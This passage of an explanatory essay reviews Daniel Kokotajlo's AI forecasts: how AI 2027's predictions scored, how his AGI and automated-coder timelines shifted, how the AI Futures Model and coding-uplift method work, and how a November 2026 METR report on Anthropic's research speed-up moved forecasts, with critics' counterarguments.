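The SWE-bench miss is worse than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when *AI 2027* made the prediction. It predicted a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. Other forecasters, in a survey about AI in 2025, were also too optimistic. They expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, so *AI 2027* did comparatively well on revenue.

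The grade for time horizon depends on whether growth is compared with the April 2025 model or with the published graph that titotal had complained about. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model at the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The first comparison is a better test of the model. The published curve is a fairer standard for judging what the team told the public, and it predicted much faster growth than occurred.

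Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged over categories of prediction, and different ways of doing so gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. This method gives more weight to categories with more predictions, and they considered it a worse guide. It counts in their favour that they didn't use it for the headline figure, since it would have made them look better.

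The two graders judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, though that judgment is harder for others to verify. In the scenario, companies advertise AI agents in mid-2025 as personal assistants that order food, but few people use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip, and it struggled to find users. The scenario also has coding agents taking instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The graders didn't think this had happened much, but they accepted the prediction as right in spirit because coding agents were working more independently, though a stricter grader might have given it half marks.

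By July 2026 newer data had raised the project's preliminary estimate to about 75%. August's range of 70 to 90% isn't directly comparable with February's 65%, because the project had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. SWE-bench had been one of the worst results, so leaving it out would by itself raise the average. The project kept its largest error, on how prominent AI would be in public opinion, but questioned whether it had picked a bad measure.

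Using a single multiplier also assumes that reality is following the scenario's path, only more slowly, which fits some parts better than others. In August the project thought that the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, had been very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the project saw no sign of this. The grades so far also don't cover the boldest claim in *AI 2027*, that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within about a year, because that process only starts in 2027 in the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's speed, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

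Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of their quantitative predictions and results, so anyone can check the calculations. No one outside the project seems to have published a full grading. The closest is FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later*, from October 2025, which covers what the scenario's forecasters thought of the researcher Andrej Karpathy's much longer timelines. It discusses changing forecasts but does not score the predictions one by one. FutureSearch is also not fully independent, since it had supplied one of the forecasts in the original timelines supplement.

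### AI 2040

The project's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, published on 9 July, contains much less that can be graded. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lawfare, which had Kokotajlo on its podcast to discuss the plan, calls the method "scenario scrutiny", meaning testing a policy by working out in detail how it might go. The policy here is for the two countries to be very open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race.

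If the two governments never make such a deal, Kokotajlo will not have made a forecasting error. But the authors claim that their plan is "plausible enough to aim for", which people can dispute now. Csaba Tóth, a reader who admired the scenario, doubted that political leaders would by 2028 come to see AI the way safety researchers do, as the story seems to require. He also thought the authors had missed the obvious possibility that the US government might simply take over the AI companies.

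## His changing forecasts and the models behind them

Kokotajlo moved his forecasts earlier until 2022, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The table gives his own medians, grouped by milestone. The AI Futures Project compiled the AGI figures up to January 2026. The other figures come from the project's later updates and from his Senate testimony.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | His median |
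|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI, as machine parity with humans | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | AGI, as machine parity with humans | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 |
| August 2021 | AGI, not defined | 2029 |
| December 2022 | AGI, not defined | 2027 |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
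| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI, as TED-AI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI, as TED-AI | About mid-2029 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 |
| September 2026 | Automation of the whole AI research process | End of 2028 |

The two oldest figures are rough. Kokotajlo put the chance of machine parity by 2040 at 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020, and the project guessed his medians from those numbers. The twenty-year drop in his median during 2020 may also be partly due to the change of question, from parity to a point of no return.

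In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo had rolled back his timeline and now forecast superintelligence in 2034. His own medians that month were late 2029 for AC and December 2030 for TED-AI. Superintelligence would come later than either, so these figures don't rule out 2034. But the article's headline is almost the same as the Guardian's, and the Guardian had mistaken Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's, so the Examiner may have repeated the error. Kokotajlo did mention 2034 in December 2025, but as the year his settings gave for AC if time horizons grew along a plain exponential, which was not the curve he preferred.

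### From time horizons to a date

In a post on X on 27 June 2026, Kokotajlo described his method as extrapolating trends, building explicit models and writing scenarios, without discounting a conclusion because it sounds strange. He compares events with his scenarios and adjusts his forecast according to how fast events follow them. In August 2026 he estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which would put AC in mid-2027. At 60%, AC would arrive in early 2028.

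The AI Futures Model covers the trends and the explicit modelling. In the version that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, the starting point is METR's time-horizon trend. The forecaster extends the trend, guesses which time horizon would be enough for AC, and reads off the date. The model then corrects for several things that a straight extension leaves out:

- Computing power and research staff may grow more slowly in future, which would delay AC.
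- AI already speeds up AI research a little and will probably do so more as it improves, which would bring AC forward.
- Later doublings of the time horizon may be easier than earlier ones.

The model tracks progress in *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. A company that learns to train an equally good AI model with half the computing power has doubled its effective compute, even if it buys no new chips. Nobody knows the right values for most of the inputs, so each forecaster supplies a range for each one. A computer then runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and the spread of arrival dates becomes the forecast. By the project's own account, only some of the inputs are based on data, and the others are intuitive guesses.

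After AC, the model mostly follows research taste. Better taste lets an AI get more out of each experiment, which produces a better AI. But good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Kokotajlo didn't trust the model very much on the date of AC, and he trusted it less on what comes after.

Kokotajlo's forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. With his other settings fixed, a curve in which each doubling is faster than the last put AC in late 2029, while a plain exponential put it five years later. The plain exponential gave 2030 if he also assumed the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months. He preferred the accelerating curve on theoretical grounds.

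In April 2026 he moved his AC median more than a year earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, he shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR revised its measurements and newer models continued the fast trend. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one. On a plain exponential with four-month doublings, that second change alone brings AC about six months closer. He made it because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was reasonable to respond to that, but a judgement about one model doesn't measure what AC requires.

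### Coding uplift

In August 2026 the project made coding uplift the model's main method, as Kokotajlo had hoped to do once the data existed. This avoids having to guess which time horizon amounts to AC. Kokotajlo had raised one month and a hundred years as possibilities, and if the horizon doubles every four months, growing from the first to the second takes about three and a half years.

The August update includes a simple version of the uplift method that anyone can work through. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1x means that AI is no help at all, so what remains is the extra speed that AI provides. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and AC at 20x. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

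log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028, the same date as the project's online calculator.

All three estimates involve a good deal of judgement. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo took his lower bound of about 1.04x from a METR study that found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and Kokotajlo presumed the figure for coding alone would be higher.

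The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was better than Anthropic's long-term trend would predict. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he respected Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that growth was slower. The two survey figures are not quite comparable, because the earlier one is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

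Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Estimate changed | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 4x instead of 2x | September 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.04x instead of 2x | April 2030 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| AC at 32x instead of 20x | September 2028 |

The last row uses the full model's median-case uplift for AC. The threshold changes the date by only about four months, but the value assumed for present uplift, which one might expect researchers to know, can change it by years.

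In August, Kokotajlo's overall median for AC was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding tasks, and AI also speeds up the research that improves it. He combined the uplift forecast with forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, then moved the result one month earlier because of the comparison with *AI 2027*. He gave a 10% chance of AC by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030.

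The three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs and left the calculation to the computer, so he hadn't simply picked the answer he wanted. But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. The methods also share most of their model, including its assumptions about how quickly effective compute will grow. If those assumptions are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

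His co-authors used the same model and reached much later dates. Lifland and colleagues report AC medians of January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for Brendan Halstead. Lifland had pushed his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the model behind *AI 2027* and thought he had been right to.

### The November 2026 update

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee there was a 50% chance that the whole research process would be automated by the end of 2028. This matches the forecast he gave his readers in August for SAR, a nearly identical milestone.

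He asked the senators for more transparency about AI companies and for a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic were each using around half of their computing power for research and development, and he suggested lowering that share to something like 10%.

Six weeks later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now expected SAR in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. An earlier reader comment on the AI Futures Project's blog listed Kokotajlo's own probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 as 23%, down from 25%. If the reader copied the numbers correctly, even the bottom of the new range was well above his estimate from a few months before.

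Kokotajlo shared the update on X the next day. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger, and that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all.

The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR had studied the company for eleven weeks, using internal data and interviews with staff. It tracked a score that combines many tests of Anthropic's models, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. Before October 2025 the score rose by about 15 points a year, and afterwards by about 29. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9x, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. Different assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x.

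METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. A pace of 1.9x is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. They stress that 1.7x faster progress is a much bigger change than 1.7x more productive employees, because employees still have to wait for experiments to run.

Kokotajlo's version of the model had been the most aggressive of the three in August, and even it gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. He had also made a more specific mistake in December 2025, when he thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two. AI companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and he didn't think they could keep expanding it so quickly. The two years are not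 over, but so far progress at Anthropic has sped up.

The project's replacement for the *AI 2027* timelines model forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the original. With Lifland's settings, about two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR's report is evidence of this kind of early speed-up. The project may have corrected real errors in the old model, such as its neglect of diminishing returns, but made this estimate less accurate.

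Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of forecasting SAR from the new evidence:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7x speed-up now | February 2027 |

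The February date deserves the least trust. The team produced it by keeping the few runs that happened to match the present situation, from a model that had assigned that situation a very low probability. Those runs may match for the wrong reasons. When the team also required them to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast moved later. The extrapolations are cruder, but they don't depend on the part of the model that had just failed. The team published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong.

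According to the update, AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later. In August, AI's contribution to software research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. One report moved it from well behind schedule to well ahead. The change probably reflects both faster progress and how poorly anyone could measure this contribution before.

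### Why others expect it later

Outsiders cannot check an important part of METR's case. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but as 凤凰网 points out, the public report omits the specific evidence for this. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic redacted material on that point too. Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, has conceded that the redacted evidence is a problem. METR's conclusion is still some evidence, because its investigators saw more than the public can.

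The blogger Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR ruled out training compute as a main cause, but not the compute researchers use for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up progress by 1.24x with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did increase experimental compute faster than before, because more productive researchers can make better use of it.

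This is a strong objection to the 80% figure. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI started the acceleration, since by Tadepalli's account Anthropic would be adding computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive. But the extra computing power matters for a forecast, because a company can't keep raising experimental compute above trend indefinitely, and an acceleration that depends on it may not last.

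Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that AI made their work as much as 12x faster. He had earlier calculated that a 7x speed-up of researchers' work would make overall progress about 1.6x faster. He now points out that a 7x speed-up would imply Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3x, which would make overall progress only 1.10x to 1.12x faster.

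OpenAI's question understates the total effect because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher. But Kokotajlo had discounted such self-reports in August, when he estimated the current uplift at half of what Anthropic's staff claimed. METR's measured pace of progress supports the November forecast better than the polls do.

His other main objection is about the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied AI research at one company, where results are relatively easy to test. An AI that matches the best lawyers, managers and biologists may need data that AI research can't supply. People who expect AGI to take decades often give this reason, and METR's report has no evidence on it.

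In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) treats the report as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. He asks whether better AI produces enough extra research to make the next improvement come faster, even without more computing power. If it does, rapid progress after SAR is more likely, but Tadepalli's question about data from other fields would remain unanswered. The 2027 forecast for SAR therefore has considerably better support than the forecast for TED-AI.

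Several AI forecasters accept that the acceleration is real. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft, so her agreement with Kokotajlo is not fully independent. Tadepalli and Cotra both drew on Greenblatt's work, so people on opposite sides of this argument rely on some of the same modelling.

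Zvi Mowshowitz's view falls between those of Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the forecasters were right to move their forecasts earlier, but that some people are now overreacting and that much of the news should have been obvious months before.

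Ege Erdil's disagreement is larger. In their November debate, he gave a 20% chance of something close to TED-AI before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's 20% is below even the 35% at the bottom of the November update's range, although the update's deadline was a year earlier.
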